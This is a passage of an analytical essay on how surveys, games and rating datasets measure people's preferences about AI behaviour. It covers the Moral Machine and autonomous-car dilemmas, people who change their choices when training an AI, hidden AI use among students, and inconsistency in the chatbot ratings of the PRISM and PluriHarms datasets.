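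People were much less keen to own a car that would sacrifice its passengers to save more people. In a survey of 259 people who imagined riding with someone else, such as a family member, the median likelihood of buying a car was 19 out of 100 if it would sacrifice them both, and 50 if it would protect them even if it killed 10 or 20 pedestrians. Another 267 people divided 100 points among several ways of programming a car, once for how moral each was, once for how comfortable they were with other people's cars having it, and once for how likely they were to buy a car that had it. A car that killed its passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality, 50 for other people's cars and 33 for their own.

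Social desirability bias could explain the gap if people praised the self-sacrificing car because that is the noble answer. But they may have been sincere. Someone who both walks and drives is safest if other people's cars spare pedestrians and her own car protects her. She can also believe that sacrificing the passenger is right, yet not want to be that passenger.

The second explanation fits the answers better. People who mainly wanted to look good could have said they would buy the self-sacrificing car, since saying so had no consequences for them. Instead, respondents told researchers that they would rather own one that might kill ten pedestrians. The bias may still have affected both answers. If people felt they ought to be willing to buy the self-sacrificing car, their real willingness was even lower than 19. None of the six surveys compared answers given under more and less private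 conditions, so they can't settle this.

When Bonnefon and colleagues asked 376 people whether the law should require such sacrifices, average agreement was below the midpoint in every scenario. This is harder to explain, since someone who wants other people to bear a cost often has reason to accept a law that makes everyone bear it, because she gains more from their compliance than she loses from her own. In a further survey of 393 people, the median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without such a law and 21 with it.

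People may have overstated their moral approval, or they may see these sacrifices the way many people see donating a kidney to a stranger, as admirable but not something the law should require. The survey on legal requirements offers some support for the second explanation. People thought the sacrifice about equally moral whether a human driver or a computer made it, but they were even less willing to require it of human drivers.

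The answers about buying were hypothetical, because nobody could buy either car. *What might matter in autonomous cars adoption* (2018) cites these results as a reason to be careful about drawing early conclusions from public surveys. Bonnefon and colleagues themselves warn that the gap in purchase intentions reflects opinion on a very new issue and may not last.

### The Moral Machine

The same three researchers then helped build the Moral Machine, a website that opened in June 2016. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues report in *The Moral Machine Experiment* (2018) that it collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

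Each dilemma showed a car with failed brakes and two possible outcomes, and users clicked on the one they preferred. In each outcome, the car killed one group of one to five characters and spared the other group. There were 20 types of character, including a pregnant woman, a male doctor, a homeless person and a cat. Users saw the dilemmas in sets of 13. One was completely random, and the other 12 tested six features, with two dilemmas each for species, number, age, gender, fitness and social status. The website also randomly varied whether the car would have to swerve, whether one group was inside it, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally.

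Because the software varied these features at random, the researchers could estimate how much each one mattered. They took the probability that users spared characters with a feature and subtracted the probability that they spared characters without it. For youth, the difference was 0.49. If p is the share of choices between younger and older characters that spared the younger ones, then

p − (1 − p) = 0.49

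and so p is about 0.745. Users saved the younger group roughly three times in four.

The strongest preferences were for saving humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Users also had weaker preferences for saving women over men, athletes over overweight people, and executives over homeless people. Preferences differed between cultures. For example, the preference for the young was much weaker in a group of countries that included Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia.

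Users chose to take part, so the sample was not representative. Among the 492,921 who completed an optional questionnaire about themselves, most were men, had been to college, and were in their twenties or thirties. Awad and colleagues reweighted the American answers to match the population on gender, age, income and education, and the preferences mostly kept the same direction and order. This is reassuring, but people who choose to play a game about fatal car crashes may be unusual in other ways. The researchers accept that policymakers shouldn't treat the results as decisive.

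Users may also have been trying to look good. After each set of 13 dilemmas, the website showed them which characters they had spared and sacrificed most, and let them share the summary with friends. But the choices users made in their first set, before seeing any summary, showed the same preferences in the same order.

A bigger problem is that users had no button to say that the car should ignore a feature. *How does the method change what we measure* notes that research on these dilemmas typically relies on forced choices between two options. A user who thought gender irrelevant still had to save either the women or the men. She could choose on other grounds, perhaps by always letting the car go straight on. But if she broke the tie by thinking "women and children first", her answer would look the same as that of someone who firmly believed that cars should favour women.

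Suppose 10 users in 100 believe cars should favour women and the other 90 want cars to ignore gender. If the 90 choose at random, 55 of the 100 save the women, and the Moral Machine's measure is 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10. If 80% of the 90 break the tie in favour of women, 82 of the 100 save them and the measure is 0.64. Users believe the same things in both cases, but the second result looks like strong public demand for cars that discriminate. That apparent preference would be partly a product of the task, like the preferences between bets in Slovic's research.

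### An option to treat people equally

Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested whether people's answers change when they can decline to favor either group. They surveyed 2,352 people from the United States and Britain, in samples chosen to match each country's population fairly closely. They randomly assigned some people to choose, for example, whether cars should kill men to save women or kill women to save men. The others could also say that cars should treat men's and women's lives equally.

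The forced choices closely matched the Moral Machine's results, which suggests that the website's unusual sample wasn't the main cause of its findings. When forced to choose, 87.7% of people saved women over men, but 97.9% chose to treat them equally when the survey offered that option. About 80% also chose equal treatment for children and elderly people.

If those who wanted equality had tossed coins when forced to choose, only about half of the answers would have favoured women:

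0.979 × 0.5 + 0.021 = 0.51, or 51%

Even this assumes that everyone who rejected equality wanted to save women. Most of the 87.7% must therefore have come from people who would have chosen equal treatment if they could, but who mostly chose to save women when they couldn't.

In another of Bigman and Gray's studies, 993 Americans chose between two cars. One car's decisions depended only on features of the situation, such as how many people it could save and whether it would have to swerve. The other's also depended on people's age, gender and status. Nearly 90% chose to allow the first car on the road.

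In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), Awad and his colleagues accepted that users of their website couldn't explicitly ask for equality, but argued that offering this option makes answers more sensitive to social desirability and wording. Two of Bigman and Gray's options mentioned killing, while the third promised to treat lives equally. It would be just as accurate to describe the third option as letting the car "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people".

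Bigman and Gray had partly anticipated this. They asked another 843 Americans the same questions, but reworded the third option to state that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still chose it for gender, fitness and status. But according to the reply, support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions, so the wording did matter. Neither team reports testing the harsher version.

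The reply also presented unpublished data from the Moral Machine. After the dilemmas, users could set a slider for each feature to show how much it should matter. The slider for age had a baby at one end and an elderly person at the other, and users could put it in the middle to favour neither. In all, 585,531 people moved at least one slider. The table compares their answers with those of Bigman and Gray's respondents.

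| Feature | Preference in Moral Machine choices | Answers when equality was an option | Sliders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Women | 92.6% ignore it | Mostly equal |
| Fitness | Fit people | 88.8% ignore it | Mostly equal |
| Social status | Executives | 84.7% ignore it | Mostly equal |
| Age | Young people | About 80% treat equally | Favour the young |
| Crossing legally | People who obey the law | 53.1% favour the law-abiding | Favour the law-abiding |

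("Mostly equal" means that equality was the most common answer. The figure for age comes from Bigman and Gray's first survey, with the gentler wording, and the other percentages come from the reworded one.)

The slider answers don't settle the dispute over age. Each slider started at an estimate of the user's preference based on their earlier choices, so someone who had saved the young in the dilemmas had to move the slider to say that age shouldn't matter. Awad and colleagues checked the answers of people who had moved each slider and found the same pattern, but those people may have stopped too close to where the slider started. Users had also just worked through dilemmas in which they could choose whom to save by age.

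On gender, fitness and status, however, both methods suggest that people mostly want equal treatment. Awad and colleagues think the dilemmas may have revealed an implicit bias against people of lower status, which users would probably be unhappy to see cars act on. Bigman and Gray likewise argue that if the website had made people choose between Black and white victims, the results might have shown a racial bias, but that wouldn't mean people wanted racist cars.

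The Moral Machine left out uncertainty as well as equality. Its characters were certain to die unless the car spared them, whereas real software could at best estimate the risks. *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2021) reports experiments in which participants programmed their car to save either the driver or five pedestrians. Most saved the pedestrians, but the risk of injury affected their choices.

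### Germany's rule against choosing between victims

Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) had already strictly prohibited distinctions between victims based on personal features such as age, gender, and physical or mental constitution. The transport minister had appointed its 14 members, including philosophers, lawyers, theologians and engineers, in 2016 to write ethical rules for automated driving. In *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, an interview published by the Technical University of Munich, commission member Christoph Lütge says the reason for the prohibition is human dignity, which he calls inviolable.

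Some of the commission's other rules fit the Moral Machine's results. Cars must accept harm to animals if this prevents injury to people, as most users wanted. The commission also said that programming cars to reduce the number of injuries might be justifiable, although it banned offsetting one victim against another.

The clash is over age. Awad and colleagues warned that any government giving children no special status would have to explain why, and would face a strong backlash when a car sacrificed children. But judging by Bigman and Gray's first survey, about 80% of people in Britain and the United States agree with the German rule. A minister could have judged the rule unpopular from one survey and very popular from the other. The backlash might still come, because people who support equal treatment in a survey may feel differently after a car has killed a child.

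The commission didn't base its rule on a poll, and the rule could be right even if most people opposed it. It also said that real dilemmas between one life and another depend too much on the situation for software to settle them in a way that is beyond ethical question.

### Turning the answers into votes

In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) proposed a four-step system for letting the public decide such cases through an automated vote. They built a working version from 18.25 million Moral Machine decisions by 1.3 million people.

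1. Voters compare pairs of outcomes. The system describes each outcome with a list of numbers, x, such as how many women, children or dogs would be in the group.
2. The system learns a list of weights, β, for each voter, showing how much each feature affects her choices. Multiplying the weights by the features and adding up the results gives a score, β·x, for each outcome. The probability that she prefers outcome x to outcome z is Φ(β·x − β·z), where Φ is a function that turns a difference in scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 1 gives about 84%.
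3. The system averages all the voters' weights, because a car about to crash has no time to consult 1.3 million separate models.
4. In an emergency, the car calculates the average score of each available outcome and picks the highest.

Noothigattu and colleagues proved that, under the system's assumptions about how preferences vary, many common voting rules would accept this outcome as a winner. In tests on the Moral Machine data, the averaged model picked the same winner as a much slower vote using individual voters' models 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% with ten. These figures measure how well the averaged model reproduces the vote, not whether the vote reflects what people want.

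The researchers acknowledged that users might be poorly informed or choose too quickly, but believed that much of this noise would cancel out in the later steps. Bigman and Gray's results show why that may fail. Suppose that 98 voters in 100 want cars to ignore gender, but most of them save women when they have to choose. The system treats their choices as preferences, so the average weight for a woman is higher than for a man. If a car must kill either a man or a woman who are otherwise alike, it kills the man every time, however small the difference in weights. Almost none of the voters wanted this, and a fairer voting rule wouldn't help, because it would count the same votes. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) showed that many other voting rules choose the same outcome.

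The system doesn't have to consider gender. Noothigattu and colleagues questioned whether gender and profession should affect who lives, and they intended the vote only for cases that the law leaves open. In a country that enforced the German rule, designers would have to remove age and gender before the vote. Elsewhere, somebody would have to decide which features to remove, and they couldn't base that decision on the comparisons because voters had no way to reject a feature.

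Designers could first ask voters directly whether each feature should count, as Bigman and Gray did, and then use comparisons only for the features that most people accept. That would probably remove gender, fitness and status. The result for age might depend on whether the question described ignoring age as equal treatment or as indiscriminate killing. AI developers face a similar problem when they ask people to rank chatbot responses chosen in advance, because a respondent may dislike all of them.

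## People who train an AI or are asked whether they use one

People who rate chatbot responses usually know that an AI will learn from their choices, which may change what they choose even when no interviewer is present. Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis tested this with a bargaining game in which players could lose money by rejecting an offer.

### Turning down money

In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to split a sum of money with a responder. If the responder accepts, each gets the agreed share, and if she refuses, neither gets anything. According to *Cognitive process underlying ultimatum game*, most proposers offer 40–50% of the total, and responders tend to reject offers below 30%, although a responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero. Someone who turns down $2 out of $10 gives up $2 to stop the other player from getting $8.

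*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments with this game. Each had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* (2024). The researchers told some responders that their choices would train an AI proposer and told others nothing about training. In all five, people who thought they were training an AI played differently in order to teach it to make fair offers, whether or not they could benefit.

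An earlier paper by the same team, *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023), describes two such experiments. Online participants played 24 rounds as responders, half with an AI and half with another person. Each offer gave the player $1 to $6 out of $10, and the researchers classed $1 to $3 as unfair. In every round, players in the training groups saw a picture of a webcam and the words "Offer used to train AI".

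In the first experiment, with 213 players, those in the training group expected to meet the AI in a later session and rejected more unfair offers than the control group. The two groups treated fair offers alike. The reported statistics imply a gap of about 0.36 standard deviations in how often people accepted unfair offers, which is modest compared with the differences between individual players.

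The second experiment added a group who knew that only other people would meet the AI they trained. This group rejected unfair offers about as often as the group who expected to meet the AI themselves. Both groups rejected more unfair offers than the control group, by roughly 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations. Both also rejected more offers of $4, so the shift wasn't limited to offers that the researchers considered unfair.

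The university says that fairness may have cost players "a few bucks", but in these two experiments it cost far less. The researchers picked one round at random and paid a bonus of 5% of what the player had earned in it. If each amount came up four times, a player who rejected every unfair offer could expect to lose

(1/24) × 4 × ($1 + $2 + $3) × 0.05 = $0.05, or 5 cents

That shows the players valued fairness somewhat, but not that they would give up a day's pay for it. Treiman and colleagues point out that people accept unfair offers more often when the stakes are higher.

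### Why did they do it?

Players may have done this because they expected to benefit. In the first experiment, the bonus would rise to 15% in the later session. Rejecting $2 cost a player at most 10 cents, and she could gain 45 cents later if this taught the AI to offer her $5 instead. But that benefit can't explain why people did the same when only others would face the AI. Treiman and colleagues suggest they might have hoped that other players would train a fair AI for them in return.

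Players may instead have been trying to teach the AI to treat people fairly, or they may have wanted to look fair to the researchers. The table shows how each motive should change the number of rejections compared with a control group.

| Who would deal with the AI later | Expecting to benefit | Teaching a norm | Looking good | What players did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The player, receiving its offers | More | More | More | Rejected more |
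| Only other people | No change | More | More | Rejected more |
| Nobody in the study | No change | No change | More | Rejected more |
| The player, making offers to it | Fewer | More | More | Still rejected unfair offers |

The third row comes from TRIADS, the university institute that funded the work, and describes a version in which nobody in the study would meet the AI. The results were very similar, which counts against the explanation that players hoped for a favour in return. It also weakens the explanation that they were trying to teach the AI, though some may have cared on principle how it behaved, or assumed that somebody would eventually use it.

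The last row comes from a follow-up, *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025). In its three experiments, the AI learned how to *respond* to offers from the player or from other people. A selfish player who was going to make offers to the AI should have accepted unfair offers, both to earn more immediately and to teach the AI to accept her own unfair offers later. Players in the training groups still rejected unfair offers. This shows that they passed up an easy chance to profit, but it isn't evidence of deliberate teaching, because people also reject unfair offers when no AI is involved.

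Players' desire to look good could explain the results in every row, but only because it predicts much the same thing in all of them. None of these conditions varied whether the researchers could see a player's choices. The webcam picture makes that explanation harder to judge, because it may have made players feel watched, and the control group never saw it. Showing the control group the same picture with the words "Offer recorded" would help separate the effect of training an AI from the effect of feeling observed. A stronger test would let the AI learn from players' choices without the researchers seeing any individual's choices.

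The team hadn't asked players about their motives, but Wouter Kool, one of the researchers, thought the experiment might simply have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers, according to Washington University in St. Louis. The words on the screen could have made players think about fairness, as the question about American reporters did in the survey on Communist journalists. In that case, players wouldn't have been trying to look good or to teach the AI anything.

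Players who had trained an AI also kept playing the same way when Treiman and colleagues invited them back and told them that their choices would no longer train one. The researchers call this a habit, but players may also have wanted to stay consistent, or may have decided during the first session that $3 out of $10 was too little. Deliberate teaching can't easily explain their choices in the second session, because they no longer had an AI to teach.

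Expecting to benefit has the least support of the three motives. The experiments don't show how much each of the other two, wanting to teach the AI and wanting to look good, contributed.

### What the AI would learn

Players gave up money, so their choices were more than cheap talk, meaning claims that cost nothing to make. But the payments don't show which choices reflect their values. Suppose a woman accepts $3 in an ordinary game but rejects it when she is training an AI. She may think $3 is fair and be putting on a show during training. Or she may think it unfair in both games but want the money when only her own bonus is at stake. Both choices involve real payments, so neither can serve as the benchmark for the other. Whether to count a norm she teaches on purpose as bias is a moral question.

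A small shift in people's choices can have a large effect on what an AI does. Suppose that people normally accept $3 out of $10 in 80% of cases and $4 in 90%. An AI that wants to keep as much as possible would expect to earn

- 0.8 × $7 = $5.60 by offering $3
- 0.9 × $6 = $5.40 by offering $4

and so it would always offer $3. If knowing about the training lowers acceptance of $3 to 65%, the AI expects only $4.55 from that offer and always offers $4 instead. It has become more generous because it overestimates how often people would reject $3 in an ordinary game. The players in the 2023 experiments couldn't work any of this out, because the researchers never told them how the AI would learn. Treiman and colleagues expect that people would reject more offers if they knew the AI was trying to maximise its own earnings.

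People don't always use this influence to promote fairness. In 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from conversations on Twitter. Users deliberately taught it to post racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours. Even well-meaning people can disagree about what is fair. Treiman and colleagues give the example of allocating kidneys, where waiting time, age and urgency can each favour a different patient.

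Developers can't easily measure the effect among people they pay to rate chatbot responses, because those people know what their ratings are for. A developer could compare them with a group who make the same choices, but would have to hide from that group that an AI will learn from those choices.

### Admitting to using AI

People may also change their behaviour to avoid looking dependent on AI. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants could replace their own answers with an AI's recommendations. Some knew that a researcher would review how they used the AI. When the AI disagreed with their first answer, the control group followed it 79% of the time, and those who expected a review followed it about 72% of the time. Everyone's pay depended only on performance, and those who expected a review performed worse. This makes the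 image explanation of the ultimatum game results more plausible, because people gave up likely earnings when they expected a researcher to review their choices.

Survey respondents can hide their use of AI without penalty. Existing surveys of AI use disagree by up to 40 percentage points within the same setting, according to *Underreporting of AI Use*. To test whether social desirability bias could explain this, Ling, Kale and Imas (2026) asked 338 undergraduates at the University of Chicago about their own use of AI and that of their peers. About 60% said they used it, but the figure for their peers was about 90%.

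Researchers ask students about their peers' AI use because a student may not want to admit using AI herself but has less reason to protect the reputation of students in general. The University of Chicago's *Are Students Hiding Their AI Use?* explains that students' answers about themselves and about their peers should give about the same figure if everyone is honest and well informed, since the students surveyed are one another's peers. Unlike a list experiment or a private coin toss, a question about peers may also avoid bias from self-image, because the student doesn't have to describe herself.

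But students may overestimate how many of their peers use ChatGPT because they hear people talking about it and see it open on laptops. The researchers themselves raise this rival explanation, according to The Hechinger Report. Research on alcohol, drugs and sex has found similar gaps between what students say they do and what they think others do, and students often overestimate how much their peers drink.

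Suppose that p is the true share of students who use AI, h is the share of users who deny it, and e is how far students overestimate their peers' use. If non-users answer honestly, then

share who admit using AI = p(1 − h)

estimate for peers = p + e

and so

gap = ph + e

The survey's two numbers are not enough to determine how many students use AI, how many users deny it and how much students overestimate their peers' use. If students judge their peers correctly, 90% use AI and a third of users deny it. If nobody lies, 60% use it and students overestimate by 30 points. The numbers fit equally well if 75% use it, a fifth of users deny it and students overestimate by 15 points.

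The wording of the question may also have contributed to the gap. In Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI* (2025), Alex Imas describes asking about "a representative friend", and The Hechinger Report says 90% believed the average student used AI. If students gave a yes or no answer about one typical person, the two percentages measure different things. Suppose 60% of students use AI and everybody knows it. Every student could truthfully say that the typical student uses it, which would produce a 40-point gap without any lying or overestimation.

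Answers about how often students use AI avoid this problem, but Imas compares a median with a mode. He says the median answer for peers was four to five days a week, while the most common answer for students themselves was zero to one. If 40% of students don't use AI at all, zero to one could easily be the most common answer even if many others use it every day.

The researchers asked another 98 undergraduates to explain the gap. Most of the explanations were about shame and the fear of seeming incompetent. Some said admitting to using AI was like admitting to being "lazy" or unable to do coursework independently, and one thought students feared expulsion. But another thought that only a small portion of students relied on AI for coursework, and that this led some to assume most did.

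This second survey is decent evidence that students see a stigma in using AI, so they have a motive to hide it. It can't show how many actually hide it, because respondents were explaining other people's answers, and a student who wrongly believes that nearly everyone uses AI will conclude that those who deny it are lying.

Imas thinks the true figure is close to 90%, partly because he sees ChatGPT open on students' laptops when he walks through his classroom. He accepts that only records of what students do on their computers could settle the question. Seeing ChatGPT on classmates' laptops might also lead students to overestimate their peers' use.

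Workplaces could provide a better test. Imas suggests that where employers encourage AI, people might exaggerate their own use, which would reverse the gap. If the gap instead comes mainly from AI being visible, people should overestimate their colleagues' use in those workplaces too. Comparing classes that allow AI with classes that ban it could provide a similar test, especially if researchers also had records of use.

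Asking people about their peers is even less reliable for values than for AI use, because students can see some of their friends using AI, but nobody can see what other people privately think a chatbot should do. Suppose the teacher and all her colleagues privately put the rule on religious jokes at 40, but each believes the others would put it at 80. They would answer 50 if asked for their own views, as in the earlier model, and 80 if asked about one another's. The second answer is four times as far from the truth as the first.

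## Ratings used to train chatbots

Researchers can check whether a rater scores the same chatbot response the same way twice, even though they can't observe what she privately thinks of it. If she gives it 90 on Monday and 20 on Thursday, at least one score is a poor guide to her view, and she may not have a view. Ghafouri and colleagues ran checks of this kind on two public collections of ratings, PRISM and PluriHarms, which they chose because most chatbot training data doesn't include the same person's ratings of similar items.

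### The two collections

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. Participants first said how important it was for a chatbot to have various qualities, such as being factual, creative or in line with their values. Most then held six conversations on topics they chose, some of them deliberately controversial. Up to four models answered each opening message, and participants rated every response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded each rating as a score from 1 to 100 but didn't show participants the number. They continued with the model they had rated highest, which then gave two responses to each message, and they rated both. The dataset contains 8,011 conversations with 21 models.

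*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) contains ratings of prompts, the messages people send to a chatbot, rather than of responses. The researchers asked 100 people in the United States to score the same 150 prompts for potential harm from 0 to 100, imagining that an AI had answered each one helpfully and accurately. A question about the weather in Seattle marked 0, and a request for help with child trafficking marked 100. A language model had written 11 versions of each of 5,692 requests, ranging from harmless to plainly harmful, and the researchers chose most of the 150 from the middle of that range, where people disagree most.

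### Scoring similar things twice

Ghafouri and colleagues used software that represents a text's meaning as a list of numbers, and paired prompts whose lists were similar. On a scale where 1 is a match, they required a similarity of at least 0.9 in PRISM but only 0.7 in PluriHarms, where nobody scored the same prompt twice. They called a pair inconsistent if one person's two scores differed by at least 15 points, roughly one standard deviation of the shifts in a typical person's scores.

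By this standard, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent. Pairs of scores picked at random would be inconsistent about 72% of the time (0.85² ≈ 0.72), so most of these ratings were far from random.

Both percentages probably overstate the problem. In PRISM, only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had exactly the same prompt and response. The other 71 differed at least slightly in wording, and different responses can deserve different scores.

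The PluriHarms figure has a bigger flaw. The 673 comparisons come from just seven pairs of prompts, and in four of those pairs Ghafouri and colleagues themselves judged one prompt to be more harmful than the other. For example, they thought it worse to ask what personal details a named school keeps on its pupils than to ask how it records grades. In 106 cases, people scored the worse prompt more than 15 points higher, as they should have. The paper's appendix classes these answers as consistent, yet they count towards the 35.7%. (The main text defines the classes differently, but only the appendix's definitions fit the average scores.)

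The other three pairs ask for much the same thing in different words, so they make a fairer test. Across 281 comparisons, the two ratings differed by more than 15 points in 29.2% of cases and by more than 30 in 16.7%. The share of people whose ratings differed by more than 30 points depended heavily on the content. It was 5% for two harmless questions about the education of executives at Goldman Sachs and 24% for two requests about a nuclear reactor.

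One person gave 100 to the request for ways to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to the request for ways to raise a reactor's power by changing boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that the rater responded to the wording rather than the meaning. But someone who doesn't know what boron does in a reactor might think the second request is about running a power station efficiently. She could have a firm view on sabotaging reactors and still fail to recognise an example of it, much as Achen argued that people with stable attitudes have trouble with vague questions. The average scores, 79.6 and 64.7, suggest that many people found the second request less alarming.

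Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the typical PRISM participant was inconsistent on 56.4% of the similar pairs they rated, which is hard to reconcile with the overall figure of 19.9%. The paper doesn't explain the difference. An appendix that uses the same similarity threshold counts 43,933 pairs in PRISM, of which 54.9% were inconsistent. The 56.4% seems to come from a pool like that one. This larger pool may include pairs of different models' responses to the same opening message, since 8,011 conversations with up to six such pairs each could supply about 48,000. If so, much of this "inconsistency" is participants rating some responses above others, as PRISM asked them to do.

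### Four kinds of response

Ghafouri and colleagues divide ratings into four kinds and propose a way to detect each.

| Kind of response | How to detect it | What to do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | Repeat the item later: scores swing widely even on content that gives nobody a reason to care | Leave it out or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | Reword the item: scores change although the meaning hasn't | Ask more carefully and interpret with caution |
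| Measurement artifact, such as a misread task | Change the order of the responses, or look for scores that make no sense | Fix the task or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference | Scores hold up over time and across wordings, and fit the person's related views | Use it for training |

Some artifacts pass all of these checks. For example, one rater may consistently take "helpful" to mean informative, while another may consistently take it to mean emotionally supportive. To notice this, a developer would have to interview raters or compare how different groups use the word.

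The researchers then classified 44 cases in PRISM where one person had scored the same response, from the same model and to the same prompt, at least 15 points apart. They called 25 of these non-attitudes (57%), 14 constructed preferences, four artifacts and one a genuine but unsettled preference. In one non-attitude, a participant wrote "Hello", got the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?", and scored it 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Their example of a constructed preference is a neutral answer to whether Kanye West is a good role model, which one person scored 87 and 54. She may have found it balanced the first time and evasive the second.

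The 57% describes only the 44 cases that Ghafouri and colleagues picked because they were inconsistent, not ratings in general. The 25 non-attitudes among them are less than 4% of the 683 similar pairs. The "Hello" exchange alone could account for three of the 25, because three scores make three pairs. Part of the result also follows from the method. The researchers called a case a non-attitude when they could think of no plausible reason to prefer one score to another, so it isn't surprising that they put all 18 cases of greetings, thanks and similar small talk in that group. They accept that other researchers might classify borderline cases differently.

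Some of these scores may also be less odd than they look. Participants rated opening responses side by side, so a plain greeting might get 100 beside three clumsy ones and 50 beside three that were just as good. Other cases may not be repeats over time, because after the opening message PRISM participants saw two responses from the same model, and these could be identical. In one published example, a participant thanked the chatbot for its advice, then scored the same reply about investing money 100 and 50. That exchange is unlikely to have happened word for word in two conversations. If the two replies appeared together, she may have rated one and neglected the other, which would be carelessness rather than the absence of a view.

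### Are consistent raters stricter?

Ghafouri and colleagues claim that inconsistency makes ratings more lenient, a bias that developers can't remove by averaging across raters. They report that the more consistent half of the PluriHarms raters scored prompts about 13 points more harmful than the other half did, and that filtering out inconsistent raters flipped the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

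Since nobody in PluriHarms scored the same prompt twice, they needed another measure of consistency. Three language models sorted the prompts into themes such as child harm or privacy, and the researchers kept only the labels on which all three agreed. For each rater and theme with at least five prompts, they calculated

inconsistency ratio = variance of her scores within the theme / variance expected if she had scored as many prompts picked at random

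A ratio near 1 means a rater's scores on child harm vary as much as her scores overall, and a low ratio means her child harm scores cluster together. The ratio correlated at −0.65 with the average harm score, so people with scattered scores tended to be more lenient.

The 18.6% figure is hard to reconcile with the paper's appendix, where the researchers simulated panels of five raters and counted a prompt as harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50. Compared with panels drawn from all raters, panels drawn only from the more consistent half reversed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11%), and panels drawn only from the less consistent half reversed it on 11. Together that makes 28, or 18.7% of the prompts, so the 18.6% figure may combine the two counts. The filter also removed half of the raters, though the paper's discussion describes it as removing only the most inconsistent.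 The same filter would probably flip fewer verdicts in ordinary training data, because PluriHarms deliberately favours borderline prompts, whose average scores can easily cross 50.

The 13-point gap could be a ceiling effect. A rater who scores most things near 100 has little room to vary, so she may look consistent just because she is strict. Dividing by each rater's own variance handles the simplest case, where all of her scores lie between 95 and 100. Those scores vary equally little within a theme and across themes, so her ratio stays near 1.

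It doesn't deal with a strict rater who gives low scores to harmless prompts and high scores to everything else. Suppose that two raters both give 5 to the harmless fifth of the prompts. On five prompts about child harm, the strict rater gives 90, 95, 95, 100 and 100, and the lenient one gives 40, 55, 55, 70 and 80. If each scores the remaining prompts in the same way, their ratios are

- strict: 17.5/1,336 ≈ 0.01
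- lenient: 237.5/636 ≈ 0.37

Both women put the prompts in nearly the same order, and both might give every prompt the same score again a week later. The lenient rater looks much less consistent because she had room on the scale to separate bad prompts from worse ones. Li and colleagues designed the prompts to differ in harmfulness, so a careful rater should give different scores within a theme.

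The gap may therefore come partly or entirely from how the ratio works. Asking the same people to score the same prompts a month later would settle the question. The claim would hold if strict raters repeated their own scores more closely than lenient raters did, after allowing for how little room scores near 100 have to vary.

### Inattention, averaging and cost

The inconsistencies may have a simpler explanation, which is that people weren't paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistencies remain among people who passed attention checks, and that they vary with wording and content. Li and colleagues had excluded eight of 108 participants for failing a check. But they included only three checks among more than 150 ratings, and the median participant finished those ratings and about 60 other questions in 65 minutes. A person working at that speed could pass all three checks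 and still misread a question about boron.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that averaging many inconsistent ratings doesn't cancel out errors that lean one way. They are right in principle, as the safety warning example showed, but their evidence that the errors do lean one way rests on the doubtful ratio. They make a stronger argument that statistical models of each rater's reliability don't solve the problem either. A single estimate of how noisy a rater is can't separate her non-attitudes from her constructed preferences, which are still useful if the developer knows what prompted them.

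They estimate that repeating 5% of the items in a project with 10,000 ratings would add $250 to a $5,000 budget, so cost is the weakest objection. They concede that nobody knows how common these problems are in the data companies use, or whether filtering by consistency would produce a better chatbot. A developer also couldn't screen out inconsistent people in advance, because age, politics, personality and other traits explained almost none of the differences in the ratio.

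There is decent evidence that the ratings contain stable information about individuals. When Li and colleagues gave GPT-5 a person's scores on 100 prompts, it predicted that person's scores on the other 50 with an average error of 19.5 points, compared with 25.6 when they gave it the whole group's average scores instead. If the individual scores were mostly noise, they wouldn't have produced better predictions than the group averages. However, the model may only have learned that the person scores everything high, and a stable habit of giving the respectable answer would have improved its predictions just as much.

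### Stable answers that aren't sincere

None of the consistency checks looks for social desirability bias, and the simple model from the first section implies that the bias would help people pass them. This is an inference from the model and not something researchers have shown with raters. If a person's private view shifts from one day to the next but the norm she perceives stays put, then

shift in her answers = a/(a + b) × shift in her view

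where a is the weight on her own view and b the weight on the norm. Suppose that the teacher's view of religious jokes is 30 one week and 50 the next, and that she thinks the respectable answer is 80. With her original weights of 3 and 1, she answers 42.5 and then 57.5. The gap is 15 points, so she fails the check. If the norm mattered to her as much as her own view did, she would answer 55 and then 65, and pass.

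A rater with no view who follows the norm and answers 80 every time would do best on the check, and her answers would be mistaken for a genuine preference. Dropping inconsistent raters could therefore leave a developer with a larger share of people who defer to what seems respectable. If a high harm score looks like the responsible answer, this would also make consistent raters stricter, which is a third possible explanation for the 13-point gap.

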